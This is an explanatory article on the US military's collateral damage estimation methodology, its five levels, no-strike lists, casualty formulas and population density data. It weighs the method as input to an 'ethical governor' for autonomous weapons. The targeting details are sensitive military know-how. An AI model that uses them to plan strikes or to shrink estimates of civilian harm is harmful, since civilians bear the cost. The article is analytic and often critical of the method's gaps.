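# Collateral damage estimation as battlefield input for machine ethical governors

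## What is collateral damage estimation, and what is an ethical governor?

Collateral damage estimation (CDE) means predicting, before an attack, the harm it may do to civilians and civilian objects. The United States military does this with a written procedure, the collateral damage methodology (CDM). A trained analyst works through up to five levels, from a coarse search for civilian buildings near the target to an estimate of civilian casualties. Because the steps are explicit, some authors have proposed that software could run them, or at least use the results, to check whether an autonomous weapon may fire. Software that does this check is called an ethical governor.

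The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sets out the official procedure in an instruction, CJCSI 3160.01, issued to the armed services and to the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. The latest public edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015).

### The legal duties

The law of war puts three duties on anyone who plans an attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or their property. Proportionality requires that the harm they expect to cause nearby civilians not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions are feasible steps they must take to verify the target and reduce the harm, for instance by changing the weapon or the time of the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff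 define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, judged on the information reasonably available at the time. All three duties therefore concern what attackers knew or could have found out beforehand, and a strike that kills far more people than anyone expected is not unlawful for that reason alone.

A school loses its protection and becomes a lawful target when fighters store weapons there, but a hospital used the same way stays protected until its occupants have ignored a warning from the attacker. Many places, such as power plants, telephone exchanges and ministries, are harder to classify because soldiers and civilians both depend on them. The procedure's term for these is dual-use targets. Attackers may strike them if the orders for the operation allow it, but the civilians inside still count as civilians in the estimate.

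CDE mainly serves the second and third duties. The Joint Chiefs present the methodology as an aid to obeying the law that neither limits nor increases a commander's legal rights and obligations. So an attack can be unlawful even with a finished estimate, or lawful without one.

### Where the estimate falls in the targeting process

US forces choose and strike targets in a six-phase loop called the joint targeting cycle, described in the Joint Staff's briefing slides *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009). First the commander states objectives. Intelligence staff then find, vet and rank possible targets. The third phase, capabilities analysis, includes collateral damage estimation and weaponeering, which is the choice of weapon, fuze and aimpoint to achieve a desired effect. In the fourth phase, the commander decides whether to accept the expected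 collateral damage and approves the strike or seeks approval from a higher authority. Units plan and carry out the attack in the fifth phase, and staff assess the results, including civilian harm, in the sixth.

The slides also show how this worked in Afghanistan. After someone requested a strike on a target, the staff opened a communications link with the affected units. Targeting cells at up to three headquarters worked on the estimate, calling on intelligence agencies where necessary. They then briefed the commander, who approved or rejected the strike, and the decision went back to everyone on the link.

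When a target is fleeting, there is no time for this. An air controller on the ground, an artillery observer or the aircrew may instead make a "field" estimate, usually spoken. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "a degraded mode of CDE" and want at least one certified analyst in the approval chain. They require no estimate for tank cannon, machine guns and the guns and small rockets of aircraft, up to 105 millimetres, because they reason that the danger to bystanders comes from where the rounds land and hardly at all from the explosion.

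### The editions, and what is public

CJCSM 3160.01B and CJCSI 3160.01B are different documents that are easy to confuse. CJCSM 3160.01B is a manual of 31 August 2007 on estimating collateral damage and casualties from conventional weapons. In February 2009 the Joint Staff cancelled it, along with a separate instruction on no-strike policy, and merged the two into the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), numbered CJCSI 3160.01. Lieutenant General Stanley McChrystal, then director of the Joint Staff, signed it. Edition A followed on 12 October 2012, and edition B, CJCSI 3160.01B, on 11 December 2015.

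Edition B drew on lessons from Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and the first year or so of the campaign against the Islamic State. It dropped an analysis of minimum target size from the second level and added a way to count only part of a large dual-use building.

Less is publicly known about the later editions. Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, describes edition C as classified and reports that Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used it against Islamic State targets in Iraq and Syria. Edition D dates from May 2021. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cite edition E, dated 31 July 2024, in the syllabus of the five-day course that qualifies analysts, which requires a Secret clearance. Because three revisions have followed the 2015 text, claims about current US practice that rely on it are inferences, and they may well be right about the outline but wrong about details.

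The Joint Staff approved the 2009 edition for limited release only and claimed an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, but the American Civil Liberties Union obtained a copy and put it online. The briefing slides became public through litigation, when Manes (2010) attached them to a court declaration along with the Defense Department letter that had accompanied them. In the letter, the department's lawyer wrote that it generally treats weapons fired by drones just as it treats weapons fired by other aircraft. The only other public edition, from 2015, is marked "not approved for public release" on its second page, but the department has since released it in redacted form.

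Outsiders can follow every step of the arithmetic but lack the numbers needed to reproduce a real estimate. The method depends on the collateral effects radius (CER), the hazard distance for a weapon at a given level, with allowance for errors in delivery and in locating the target. A joint technical group works out these radii from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models, and publishes them separately from the instruction, in password-protected tables on the military's Secret network. The public text also omits the population densities needed at the fifth level, giving only a blank form with a row for each type of building and empty columns for day, night and special events. Anyone who builds a governor on open sources therefore has to make up the inputs.

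### The five questions

For all its tables, the methodology comes down to five questions that somebody must answer before engaging any target. In the 2015 wording, lightly condensed, they are:

1. Has positive identification of the target been established?
2. Are there protected or collateral objects within the weapon's effects range, including civilians, human shields, possible toxic plumes and significant environmental concerns?
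3. Can the attacker spare those objects by using a different weapon or method, and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian and noncombatant casualties is the attack likely to cause?
5. Would the collateral effects be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does the decision have to go to the next level of command?

A collateral object is a civilian or protected person, building or place that is not the target but that the attack could harm. The human shields in the second question are people whom the enemy has forced or tricked into being there, and people whose reasons for being there are unknown. Those who knowingly volunteer are not counted, because the US view is that they have joined the fighting.

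The first level covers the first two questions, analysts use the next three to look for a way to answer yes to the third, and the fifth produces the casualty estimate for the fourth. No level answers the last question, which has a legal part that the commander must judge and an administrative part that depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that say when and how forces may use force. Those rules usually set a non-combatant casualty cutoff value (NCV). If the casualty estimate exceeds it, the strike needs the approval of the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated that power.

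On the 2009 slides, the first question was "Can I PID the object I want to affect?", where PID means positive identification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded it in 2015 because identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who makes the estimate. The analyst only confirms that others have done it, and stops if they have not. Yet in a footnote to the same question, the Joint Chiefs cite operational feedback that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. They give no figures, so the claim is hard to weigh. If it is even roughly true, most of the harm starts with an identification that the analyst takes as settled, and an accurate estimate does not prevent it.

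### Positive identification and the no-strike list

Positive identification is the determination that the thing to be attacked is the intended target. Its two public definitions differ. The Joint Staff's 2009 slides define it as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target under the law of war and the rules of engagement, which combines a standard of proof with a legal conclusion. The 2015 glossary instead defines it by method, as identification based on observing and analysing the target's characteristics through visual recognition, electronic systems, friend-or-foe signals or other physics-based techniques. It specifies no degree of certainty and leaves the legal question to a separate step. Neither definition gives a probability that a programmer could use in code. Staff make the identification during target development and again just before the attack,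 following procedures that each combatant command sets for itself.

The no-strike list is far closer to being machine-readable. It is a database of protected places, which each regional command must keep for its own area. To start one, staff query the military's central intelligence database for certain category codes, such as 43410 for hospitals or 77612 for mosques. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sort the entries into two categories. The more sensitive one covers embassies, religious and historical sites, aid organisations, medical facilities, schools, refugee and prisoner-of-war camps, dams, and plants that could release poisons. The other covers ordinary civilian sites, including housing, markets, stadiums, water and power facilities, banks and grain stores. Each entry needs a name, a code and accurate coordinates, and preferably a drawn outline, because automated tools give unreliable results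 when the plotted positions are inaccurate.

Planners must check every target against the latest list before an attack. Before anyone can strike a listed place, the regional commander or a designated representative must remove it from the list and record the reason. The exceptions are when intelligence confirms military use and the strike cannot wait, and when troops are taking fire from the place.

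Such a list is reliable only if it is maintained. The Defense Intelligence Agency must check it for errors such as wrong city-centre coordinates, several names for one site and wrong category codes. Analysts must also search recent imagery for places missing from the list, because a building's absence does not mean it may be attacked. They may disregard a structure only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a house without a roof.

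### The ethical governor

An ethical governor is a software component that checks a weapon system's proposed lethal action against rules people coded in advance, then permits or blocks it. Another part of the system picks the target and proposes to fire. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the best-known version of the idea in the late 2000s. He took the word "governor" from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines from running too fast. Some rules, such as a ban on firing at a hospital, need only a yes-or-no answer. To apply a rule against excessive harm, the governor needs an estimate of the expected harm.

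The military procedure for estimating collateral damage looks well suited to an ethical governor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call it "simple and repeatable" and suitable whether or not time is short, with or without an automated tool. At each level the analyst looks up a radius, checks whether a collateral object lies inside it, and records "low" or "high". A low result ends the analysis, and a high result moves it to the next level, until the last level compares a casualty number with a cutoff. These steps are already close to a computer program. The procedure also has an institutional standing that a formula from a robotics laboratory would lack, because US forces train people to use it and commanders rely on it.

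Two features of the methodology call for caution about using it in a governor. It exempts direct-fire guns, so it would provide no estimate for a robot armed with a machine gun, a fairly obvious candidate for a governor. The Joint Chiefs also write that the methodology should not be "the sole justification to impede or delay fires" on a legal military target. Under their rules, when the casualty estimate exceeds the cutoff, the decision passes to a higher authority, who may still approve the strike. A governor that simply refused at that point would be enforcing a stricter rule than the one it was built from.

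## How do the first four levels decide whether civilians are at risk?

At each of the first four levels, the analyst compares the distance from the target to the nearest collateral object, which comes from imagery, with the collateral effects radius, which comes from a table. The estimate is Low if the radius is no longer than the distance, and High otherwise. After a High, the analyst repeats the comparison at the next level, where the radius is normally shorter because the table assumes more about the weapon and how the crew will use it.

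Whoever carries out the attack must then keep to those assumptions. If a target is rated Low for one bomb with a delayed fuze, the crew may drop that bomb with that fuze, or a bomb with a smaller radius. The crew has few restrictions when the target is in empty desert and more when it is in a town. A fuze or an approach that reduces the risk to civilians nearby may also do less damage to the target or expose the aircraft to more fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the methodology as a balance between the risks to civilians, the mission and the attacking forces.

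At Levels 1 to 4, "High" means only that the analyst could not rule out harm under the assumptions made so far. High can be a final result only at Level 5.

### How a radius is built

A radius accounts for the reach of the warhead's effects and for two possible errors. The weapon may miss its aimpoint, or the aimpoint may be wrong because the target's coordinates were measured inaccurately.

The methodology expresses both errors as 90 percent distances. Circular error 90 (CE90) is the radius of the circle around the aimpoint in which 90 percent of the weapons should land. Target location error 90 (TLE90) is the distance from the recorded coordinates within which the target really lies 90 percent of the time, counting errors in height as well as on the ground. The total error (TE90) is the root sum square of the two:

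TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

A hypothetical delivery error of 6 metres and location error of 8 metres give a total error of √(36 + 64) = 10 metres, while plain addition would give 14. The formula suits independent errors because they seldom reach their worst together and in the same direction.

The technical group that produces the tables combines this total error with the reach of the warhead's effects. For a cluster weapon, it also includes the widest pattern in which the bomblets may fall. It rounds the results up, and for each guided warhead it uses the least accurate guidance system available, so the analyst does not need to know which system the bomb will carry. These choices make the radius longer than necessary.

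Other choices can understate the risk. With a 90 percent error, one weapon in ten lands farther out even when everything functions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also leave out malfunctions, unknown delivery errors, changes of tactics by the crew, and secondary explosions, such as those from a weapons cache. The radii assume soft soil and rolling ground, and on flat open terrain the danger can extend significantly farther than the tables show. That warning is fairly new, since in 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff counted flat terrain as part of the standard conditions.

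The analyst draws the radius on an image to mark the collateral hazard area. If the aimpoint is known, the area is a circle around it. If planners have chosen only a facility, the analyst measures outward from its outline, which gives a band around the site. For several unguided bombs, the measurement starts at the edge of the area where they may land, and for artillery, at the edge of the pattern in which the shells fall. Civilians and civilian property inside the hazard area face what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call an "unacceptable probability" of injury or damage.

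### The two thresholds

The criterion for an unacceptable probability depends on the level. At Levels 1 to 3, the radius ends where a person would have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound, meaning one that incapacitates and needs treatment at a medical facility. The assumed person, who is closer to a soldier than to a child, is standing unprotected on open rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform.

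The 10 percent applies to one aimpoint. Many targets need several, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the whole target the highest estimate among its aimpoints, so a target with aimpoints at 2 Low, 3 Low and 4 Low is rated 4 Low. They don't combine the risks from the separate aimpoints. If those risks were independent, a person standing just outside three circles, with nearly a 10 percent chance of a serious wound from each bomb, would have up to about a 27 percent chance of at least one serious wound.

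At Level 4 the threshold is based on damage to a building instead of harm to a person. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's overview limits the extent of blast damage to less than 1 percent "fractional structural damage", but their chapter on Level 4 limits the probability of such damage to less than 1 percent. It is unclear from the public text which limit the tables use.

The threshold is based on structural damage because people indoors are harmed mostly when the building collapses or pieces of it hit them. Yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff also write that nobody has characterised the effects of debris thrown by blast, although troops have seen that it is a significant hazard. The threshold therefore leaves part of the danger to people unmeasured.

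The 10 percent and the 1 percent are on different scales, so they do not show that Level 4 is ten times safer. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), published by CICDE, the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, makes a stronger claim about how the levels relate. Its method, which it calls totally interoperable with the American one, holds the risk to civilians constant from Level 1 to Level 4. The French defence staff sets that risk as a percentage for each theatre, and the document gives 0.1, 1 and 10 percent as examples.

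The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a risk that grows through the levels. A Low result carries the "lowest" probability of collateral damage at Level 1, a "very low" one at Level 2, and at Level 4 a risk that is "slightly elevated" for guided weapons and "elevated" for the rest. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the safety margin can shrink even if the threshold stays fixed. At Level 1 the radius is set for the weapon in the inventory whose effects reach furthest. The weapon that the crew actually drops will nearly always reach less far, so the nearest house is probably much safer than the threshold requires. By Level 4 the radius is set for the specific warhead, and most of that margin has gone. But the American threshold also measures something different at Level 4, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that the risk to a person had stayed the same.

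### Level 1: almost any weapon

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call Level 1 the most important and complex step, mainly because the later levels reuse what the analyst finds in it. Its eight parts include confirming that others have identified the target, drawing the target's outline, checking that the rules of engagement allow the attack, and deciding whether the target is dual-use. The process stops if the target has not been identified or there is no authority to attack it. A dual-use target will need a casualty estimate at Level 5 whatever the distances are.

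The analyst then draws the hazard area. The Level 1 table gives a single radius, large enough for any non-nuclear explosive weapon in the US inventory apart from some listed exceptions. The analyst searches the resulting area for places on the no-strike list, civilian structures missing from the list, and human shields.

The last two parts concern plants whose destruction could spread poison, radiation, fire or floodwater. If the target is such a plant, specialists must model the release, and their casualty figure goes into Level 5. If the plant is only near the target, the analyst first tries to find a weapon that will not reach it. If the analyst finds one, the commander still gets a warning on the final graphic about what a stray bomb could hit. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff also required specialists to model the effects of a stray bomb striking the plant. Since 2015 the commander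 has decided whether to ask for this modelling.

A target is rated 1 Low if it is properly identified, is neither dual-use nor hazardous, and has nothing civilian in the area around it. The crew may then use practically any conventional weapon with no restriction on tactics. Isolated targets will tend to get this rating more often, because one radius has to cover both the largest bombs and the least accurate ones.

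All of this depends on imagery, which goes out of date. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the combatant commands to use no imagery older than 90 days, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. The 2015 rule allows imagery of any age, but an analyst who cannot base the estimate on imagery less than 90 days old must tell the commander about the additional risk. A program could easily enforce the 2009 rule by reading the date on the image. Under the 2015 rule, somebody has to judge how much the image's age matters, which depends on whether people have since fled the area or crowded into it.

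### Level 2: guided weapons as a class

Level 2 excludes unguided weapons, which have the largest delivery errors. Its table has two radii, one for guided weapons with a single warhead and one for guided cluster weapons. Each is the largest radius for its type in the Level 3 table, so the analyst still does not have to choose a particular weapon.

Early in planning, before anyone has chosen aimpoints, the analyst measures the radius from the outline of the whole target. If that gives a High, the analyst measures again from each aimpoint. This can change the result for a long building. If a house is close to the eastern end of a warehouse, a bomb aimed at the western end may be far enough away from it.

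A Low result at level 2 permits almost any guided weapon of the type analysed and rules out unguided ones. The commander has fewer options, but the crew can still choose the bomb.

Unguided bombs and artillery skip this level because the 2015 edition removed the test that applied to them in 2009. In that test, the analyst compared the shortest side of the target with the total error of the aircraft or gun. With invented numbers, an attack on a building 40 metres wide by an aircraft with a 60-metre error would count as "unfeasible", because many of the bombs would land outside the building. Even then, the Joint Chiefs of Staff let the analysis continue to Level 3 if no guided weapon was available in time. CICDE kept a comparison of the weapon's precision with the target's size as the main criterion of the French Level 2.

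### Level 3: one warhead and one fuze

At Level 3 the analyst needs to know which warhead the planners intend to use. The weaponeering staff have usually proposed one already. The analyst may not change it alone, even to a smaller one, and has to work with that staff so that the attack still does what the commander wants.

The table for guided weapons gives each warhead an "unmitigated" radius and, for some, a "mitigated" one. The unmitigated radius is for a warhead that explodes on the surface or in the air, where fragments are normally the main danger to people nearby. The mitigated radius is for a warhead with a delayed fuze that, before it explodes, buries itself completely or enters a substantial structure, which is one with thick walls and few openings. The earth or the walls absorb the fragments, so the main danger becomes the soil and rubble the explosion throws out.

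The analyst measures the distance from each aimpoint to the nearest collateral object and compares it with the warhead's effects radius. If the object lies outside that radius, the rating is Low, and the crew must use that warhead, or one with a smaller radius, in a guided weapon. If the rating depended on the mitigated radius, the crew must also use the delayed fuze.

After a High, the next step depends on what is inside the circle:

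- If all the collateral objects are indoor ones and the warhead can use a delayed fuze, the analyst goes on to Level 4.
- If any of them is outdoors, the final result will be a Level 5 one. When there are buildings in the circle as well, the analyst still completes Level 4 to help choose the weapon.
- If the attack needs a surface or air burst to work, the analyst goes straight to Level 5, apart from a few warheads that the tables exempt.

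The Joint Chiefs of Staff count tents and cemeteries as outdoor places, along with parks and stadiums. Tents are included because canvas does not stop fragments. A target can therefore follow a different path through the levels if a refugee family nearby is in a tent rather than a house, even at the same distance from the same bomb.

Unguided bombs and shells have separate tables. For bombs, the radius depends on the aircraft and the warhead. It includes the average error for that aircraft, which is less cautious than the worst-case error used in the guided tables, even though unguided bombs are less accurate. When an aircraft will drop several unguided bombs, the estimate must also include an approach heading. For artillery, the radius depends on the gun, shell and fuze, on whether the target lies beyond half the maximum range, and on whether the crew fires on calculated data or lets an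 observer correct its aim. The estimate does not account individually for the correcting rounds, which land before the guns are properly on target.

Cluster munitions and rocket-assisted shells are not assessed beyond this level. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give neither a radius at Level 4, citing the danger of unexploded bomblets from cluster munitions and the large ballistic errors of rocket-assisted shells.

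### Level 4: the building next door

For a guided bomb, Level 4 keeps the delayed fuze, but the analyst now asks whether the blast could damage the building that the civilians are assumed to be in, rather than how far debris could hurt somebody outside. The table gives each warhead a separate radius for every listed type of structure and ranks the types by their resistance to blast.

Analysts often cannot tell from above what a wall is made of. For these cases the table has an "unknown" type, whose radius is an average for that warhead. Because the list includes both very hard and very soft types, this average is too large for a strong building and too small for a weak one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts to make every effort to find a reasonable match before choosing "unknown". They also write that the table values include assumptions meant to reduce the risk from a wrong choice,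 but they do not explain those assumptions publicly, so it is unclear to outsiders how safe "unknown" is for people in a fragile house.

The analyst also has to decide which building's construction to use in the estimate. Analysts usually choose the nearest building, because neighbouring buildings tend to be built alike. Where they differ, the analyst may use the weakest building to set the radius, or work out a separate hazard area for each building.

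These options can give different results. Suppose that a concrete office stands 30 metres from the aimpoint and a mud-brick house 45 metres away, and that the radii, invented for this example, are 25 metres for concrete and 50 for mud brick. An analyst who checks only the nearest building compares 25 with 30 and records Low. Checking each building against its own radius gives High, because the house is 5 metres too close. If the house were 55 metres away, the separate checks would give Low, but the weakest-building method would still give High because it applies the mud-brick radius to the office too.

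The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask analysts to use whichever technique best reflects the situation, apply it consistently, and tell the commander what they assumed. This is sensible advice for people, but it means that two competent analysts can assess the same street and reach different results, so the claim that the procedure is repeatable needs qualification.

A 4 Low for a guided weapon restricts the crew to a specific warhead, or one with a smaller radius, with a fuze that delays detonation until the warhead is buried or inside the target. A heading is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff highly discourage unguided bombs and artillery at this level and want them used only when no guided weapon is available. Artillery shells cannot bury themselves, so the tables exempt them from the burial requirement.

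Level 4 depends entirely on the rule that civilians are inside buildings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defend the rule on the practical grounds that nobody can predict the number or location of passers-by, so planners can protect only what they can see, sense or know about. Analysts must still include people outside in the Level 5 estimate if intelligence makes a crowd predictable, as with a parade or the traffic around a football match. They must also include people in a mapped outdoor place, for whom they go back to the longer Level 3 radius.

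The rule leaves out transient civilians, such as a driver or a woman walking to a shop. Levels 1 to 3 leave them out too. The threshold at those levels concerns a person in the open, but the analyst looks for objects and known people inside the circle, so an unexpected pedestrian is not counted. However, the radius at those levels is long enough to give some protection to anyone standing beside the nearest house, while at Level 4 it may not be.

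### Five ways to reduce the harm

Some of the restrictions above are examples of what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call mitigation techniques, of which they authorise five. An estimate may mention other methods but cannot rely on those alone.

The delayed fuze is the most important way to reduce the hazard from bombs, and the levels include it. It replaces the fragment hazard with a smaller debris hazard. It can also make the attack fail, since a bomb that explodes underground may do little damage to a target on the surface.

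An airburst does nearly the opposite. Detonating the warhead above the ground reduces the blast and debris that reach buildings and prevents a stray shell from punching through a roof, but it spreads fragments very effectively over anyone outside. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend it for artillery at Level 4, where the method already assumes that civilians are under cover. If that assumption is wrong, an airburst increases the danger to the civilians outside.

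The delivery heading matters because a warhead throws most of its lethal effects forward, within 90 degrees either side of its direction of travel. Unguided bombs also tend to fall long or short more than left or right. An approach parallel to a row of houses, or away from them, is therefore safer for civilians than one towards them. Analysts who recommend a heading should try to leave the crew a window of at least 30 degrees, but air defences may still make the heading impossible to fly.

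Shielding means that a solid building, heavy vegetation or, rarely, a hill stands between the aimpoint and the collateral object. Analysts consider it only at Level 5, where they may leave a shielded building out of the casualty count. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that ordinary line-of-sight software may misrepresent how weapons and fuzes behave, and they require the technical group to accredit any tool that estimates shielding.

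In an aimpoint offset, planners move the aimpoint until the circle no longer touches the collateral object. No level includes this step automatically. Analysts should consider it after a High result at Level 4, before estimating casualties.

### A worked example

The distances and radii in this example are invented and don't describe any real weapon. Fighters use a thick-walled concrete building as a command post, and no civilians work there. The nearest collateral object is a family house, 50 metres from the edge of the command post and 60 metres from the aimpoint in the middle of it. There is no market, park or tent nearby. The planners propose a guided bomb.

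| Level | What the radius covers | Invented radius | Distance to the house | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon | 1,000 m | 50 m | High |
| 2 | Any guided weapon with a single warhead | 400 m | 60 m | High |
| 3, unmitigated | This bomb, exploding on the surface | 250 m | 60 m | High |
| 3, mitigated | This bomb, exploding inside the target | 90 m | 60 m | High |
| 4 | This bomb, exploding inside the target, against a house of this type | 45 m | 60 m | Low |

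If the total error is 10 metres and the table adds it to the warhead's reach, debris is dangerous to a standing person up to 80 metres from the explosion, and blast to the house up to 35 metres.

From Level 1 to the mitigated row of Level 3, the radius shrinks as the crew gives up unguided weapons, then other guided weapons, then the surface burst. If they keep to these limits, less material will fly towards the house.

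The bomb, fuze, aimpoint and house are the same in the last two rows. The radius falls from 90 metres to 45 because the analyst now assumes the family is indoors. At Level 3 the analyst found that debris might wound a person standing at the house, while at Level 4 the test is whether the blast would damage the house, which it would not. A child in the yard, 60 metres from the bomb when it lands, would face the same debris hazard as in the previous row and would be too close by the Level 3 standard.

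The result would also change if the house were a tent. The target would then go to Level 5, because a tent counts as outdoors and lies within 90 metres. If the house were of a softer type with a radius of 70 metres, Level 4 would give High. But an analyst who did not recognise that type and entered "unknown", which has an average radius of 50 metres, would record Low for the same house.

### Moving targets

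The comparison is the same for a vehicle, but the distance that matters is the one at detonation, which comes after the commander approves the attack. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 300 metres during a weapon's 20-second flight, and farther if there is a delay between approval and launch. It may be alone on the road at approval and outside a school at detonation.

For a moving vehicle, analysts can draw the radius outward from each house along the likely route to mark the stretches of road where a strike would be High. If they are reasonably confident that the vehicle will be outside those stretches when the weapon explodes, the estimate is Low. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for "an appropriate amount of conservatism" about flight time, speed and manoeuvre, but do not say how much that is.

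The estimate for a moving target is less certain than it appears from the tables, because they use errors measured for fixed targets and assume that the weapon keeps updating its aim and has enough energy to follow the vehicle. The method also does not count a moving target as a substantial structure, so when a warhead explodes inside a moving truck, the estimate makes no allowance for the truck containing fragments.

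### Estimates in the field

An air controller or pilot making a quick spoken estimate should use the same concepts and tables as the analysts at headquarters, but is typically not allowed to use Level 4. This limit is reasonable because working out what a neighbouring building is made of takes time and intelligence, and Level 4 has the smallest margin. In the worked example, the controller's estimate for that bomb would have to stay at High. The options would be a warhead whose Level 3 radius fits within 60 metres, a different aimpoint, a full estimate from headquarters, or no strike.

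The Joint Chiefs of Staff want a record of these spoken estimates for later review, and let each combatant commander decide who may make them. They do not let the methodology limit the right of self-defence, so a High result alone does not prevent troops under attack from calling for fire.

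## How does the fifth level turn buildings into a casualty number?

At Level 5 the analyst estimates how many civilians the attack will kill or injure. The analyst multiplies the floor area within the weapon's reach by the number of people who normally occupy that kind of building, then compares the total with the cutoff in the rules of engagement. The Joint Staff's 2009 slides mark casualties "no" for Levels 1 to 4 and "yes" for Level 5.

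### What sends a target to Level 5

Many targets reach the fifth level because every earlier level gave a result of High. The planners have tried the available warheads, fuzes and aimpoints, and a house or a market is still inside the radius.

Dual-use targets, hazardous plants and targets with human shields go to Level 5 regardless of distance. To judge whether shields are there by choice, analysts study the pattern of life (who is normally at a place and when). Since 2015 they may also exclude involuntary shields from the casualty estimate if a different weapon or fuze would not harm them.

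A target that reaches Level 5 stays at Level 5 however low its casualty estimate is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders that attacking any such target means assuming "significant risk of collateral damage."

### The formula

The analyst fills in one line of a worksheet for each building or outdoor place that the weapon would affect:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

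The analyst calculates the affected area by multiplying the building's length, width and number of floors, then multiplying the result by the fraction of the building inside the radius, rounded to the nearest 5 percent. The population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet (about 93 square metres). The casualty factor is the share of those people the analyst counts as casualties, and must be either 1.0 or 0.25.

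The analyst adds up the lines separately for day, night and special events. The analyst then adds a head count of any human shields and any figures from the specialists who model poison, radiation or floods, and rounds the total up to a whole number.

Small errors in reading an image directly affect the casualty estimate. An analyst who mistakes a three-storey building for a two-storey one lowers its estimate by a third.

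In this formula, a casualty is a person killed or injured, with no distinction between the two. The 2009 version of the fourth question asked how many civilians the attack would injure or kill. Journalists often describe the result as a number of expected deaths, but it also includes injuries.

### The two rings

For people indoors, the casualty factor depends on how close the building is to the explosion. The analyst divides the circle around the aimpoint into an inner and an outer ring, with the boundary at half the radius on the 2009 slides. A building that reaches into the inner ring gets a factor of 1.0, and one that only the outer ring touches gets 0.25. Outdoor places get 1.0 in both rings because people there have no walls around them.

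The radius itself depends on the fuze and on where the people are. For guided bombs, the rules are:

| Where the civilians are | Bomb explodes on the surface or in the air | Bomb explodes underground or inside the target |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, in a mapped place | Level 3 unmitigated radius, factor 1.0 | Level 3 mitigated radius, factor 1.0 |
| In a neighbouring building | Level 3 mitigated radius, factor 1.0 or 0.25 | Level 4 radius, factor 1.0 or 0.25 |
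| Inside a dual-use target | Level 3 unmitigated radius, factor 1.0 | Level 3 unmitigated radius, factor 1.0 |

The bottom row is the strictest. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not assume that the walls of a dual-use building protect the people inside it from fragments, so the analyst uses the warhead's longest radius and counts everyone within it. If intelligence staff have worked out how many people are in that part of the building, the analyst uses their number instead of the one from the density table.

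The step between the two factors is abrupt. Suppose 4,000 square feet of an apartment block lie inside the radius, at an invented density of 10. If one corner of the block reaches the inner ring, the estimate is 40. If the planners move the aimpoint a metre away and the corner falls just outside that ring, the estimate drops to 10, though the danger to the residents has hardly changed. Planners may legitimately move an aimpoint to protect civilians, but near the boundary a small move can lower the estimate far more than it reduces the danger.

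### The density table

The density table has more than two dozen rows, one for each use of a building. It separates schools from universities, and light manufacturing from foundries. Houses have separate rows for richer urban areas, poorer urban areas and slums, and villages. The columns for day, night and special events are blank in the released copy.

A command that cannot make a sensible judgment about local routines uses twilight to separate the table's day and night columns. Day then runs from the start of morning nautical twilight to the end of evening nautical twilight, both of which occur when the sun is 12 degrees below the horizon. A family eating dinner just after sunset is therefore counted at the daytime density, which assumes that some of them are out. Commands can avoid this by setting their own hours from experience and intelligence.

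The combatant commands are responsible for the tables for their regions, and may use several for one country if crowding varies a lot. By 2015, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, was producing the figures with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the military with maps and imagery. The commands tell the laboratory which countries they need first. If a commander on the ground has a better figure for a particular building, the analyst uses that instead, but only while observation of the building continues.

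### What is public about the Oak Ridge data

Oak Ridge's Population Density Tables project has a data portal open only to federal users, but its researchers have published their methods. The fullest early account is *A Bayesian Machine Learning Model for Estimating Building Occupancy* (2016). Monitoring buildings directly is expensive, so the system infers occupancy from open sources, surveys, remote sensing and expert judgment. It covers more than 50 building types. It starts with a rough estimate for each type in each country, then uses Bayesian methods to revise the estimate as new observations come in.

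Observations of how a building is used can be turned into a population density. Suppose a museum is open 10 hours a day and receives 1,000 visitors a day, who each stay 2 hours. On average, 200 visitors are inside at any moment. If the museum has 100,000 square feet of floor space, its density is 2 people per 1,000 square feet, not counting staff. These numbers are invented, but real densities can be of the same order. For hospitals in the Philippines, Oak Ridge researchers put the median between 3.4 and 3.8 people per 1,000 square feet by day and about 2 by night.

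The laboratory produces low, middle and high estimates for most building types, but the Level 5 worksheet takes only one value. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the figures in the table as "standard maximum" densities, which suggests that the high estimate belongs there. But the 2016 paper describes the system's estimates as "ambient" occupancy, meaning the people normally present, and a school on an average day holds far fewer people than a full one. The public documents don't make clear how a command converts ambient estimates into a maximum density, and the choice of figure could change a casualty estimate severalfold.

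Houses matter most at night, and their densities come from censuses and household surveys. The Oak Ridge team attach no uncertainty to these estimates because they treat a census as the "truth" (Woody, Urban and colleagues, 2022, *Challenges In Modeling Residential Building Occupancy*). That is reasonable for a country with a good census. For Mali and Venezuela, the researchers had household sizes but no dwelling sizes, and had to find substitutes. They also consider the North Korean figures questionable. War tends to make the problem worse, since people counted in a census before the fighting may have fled. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team had used historical census figures, which he thought built a bias into their models.

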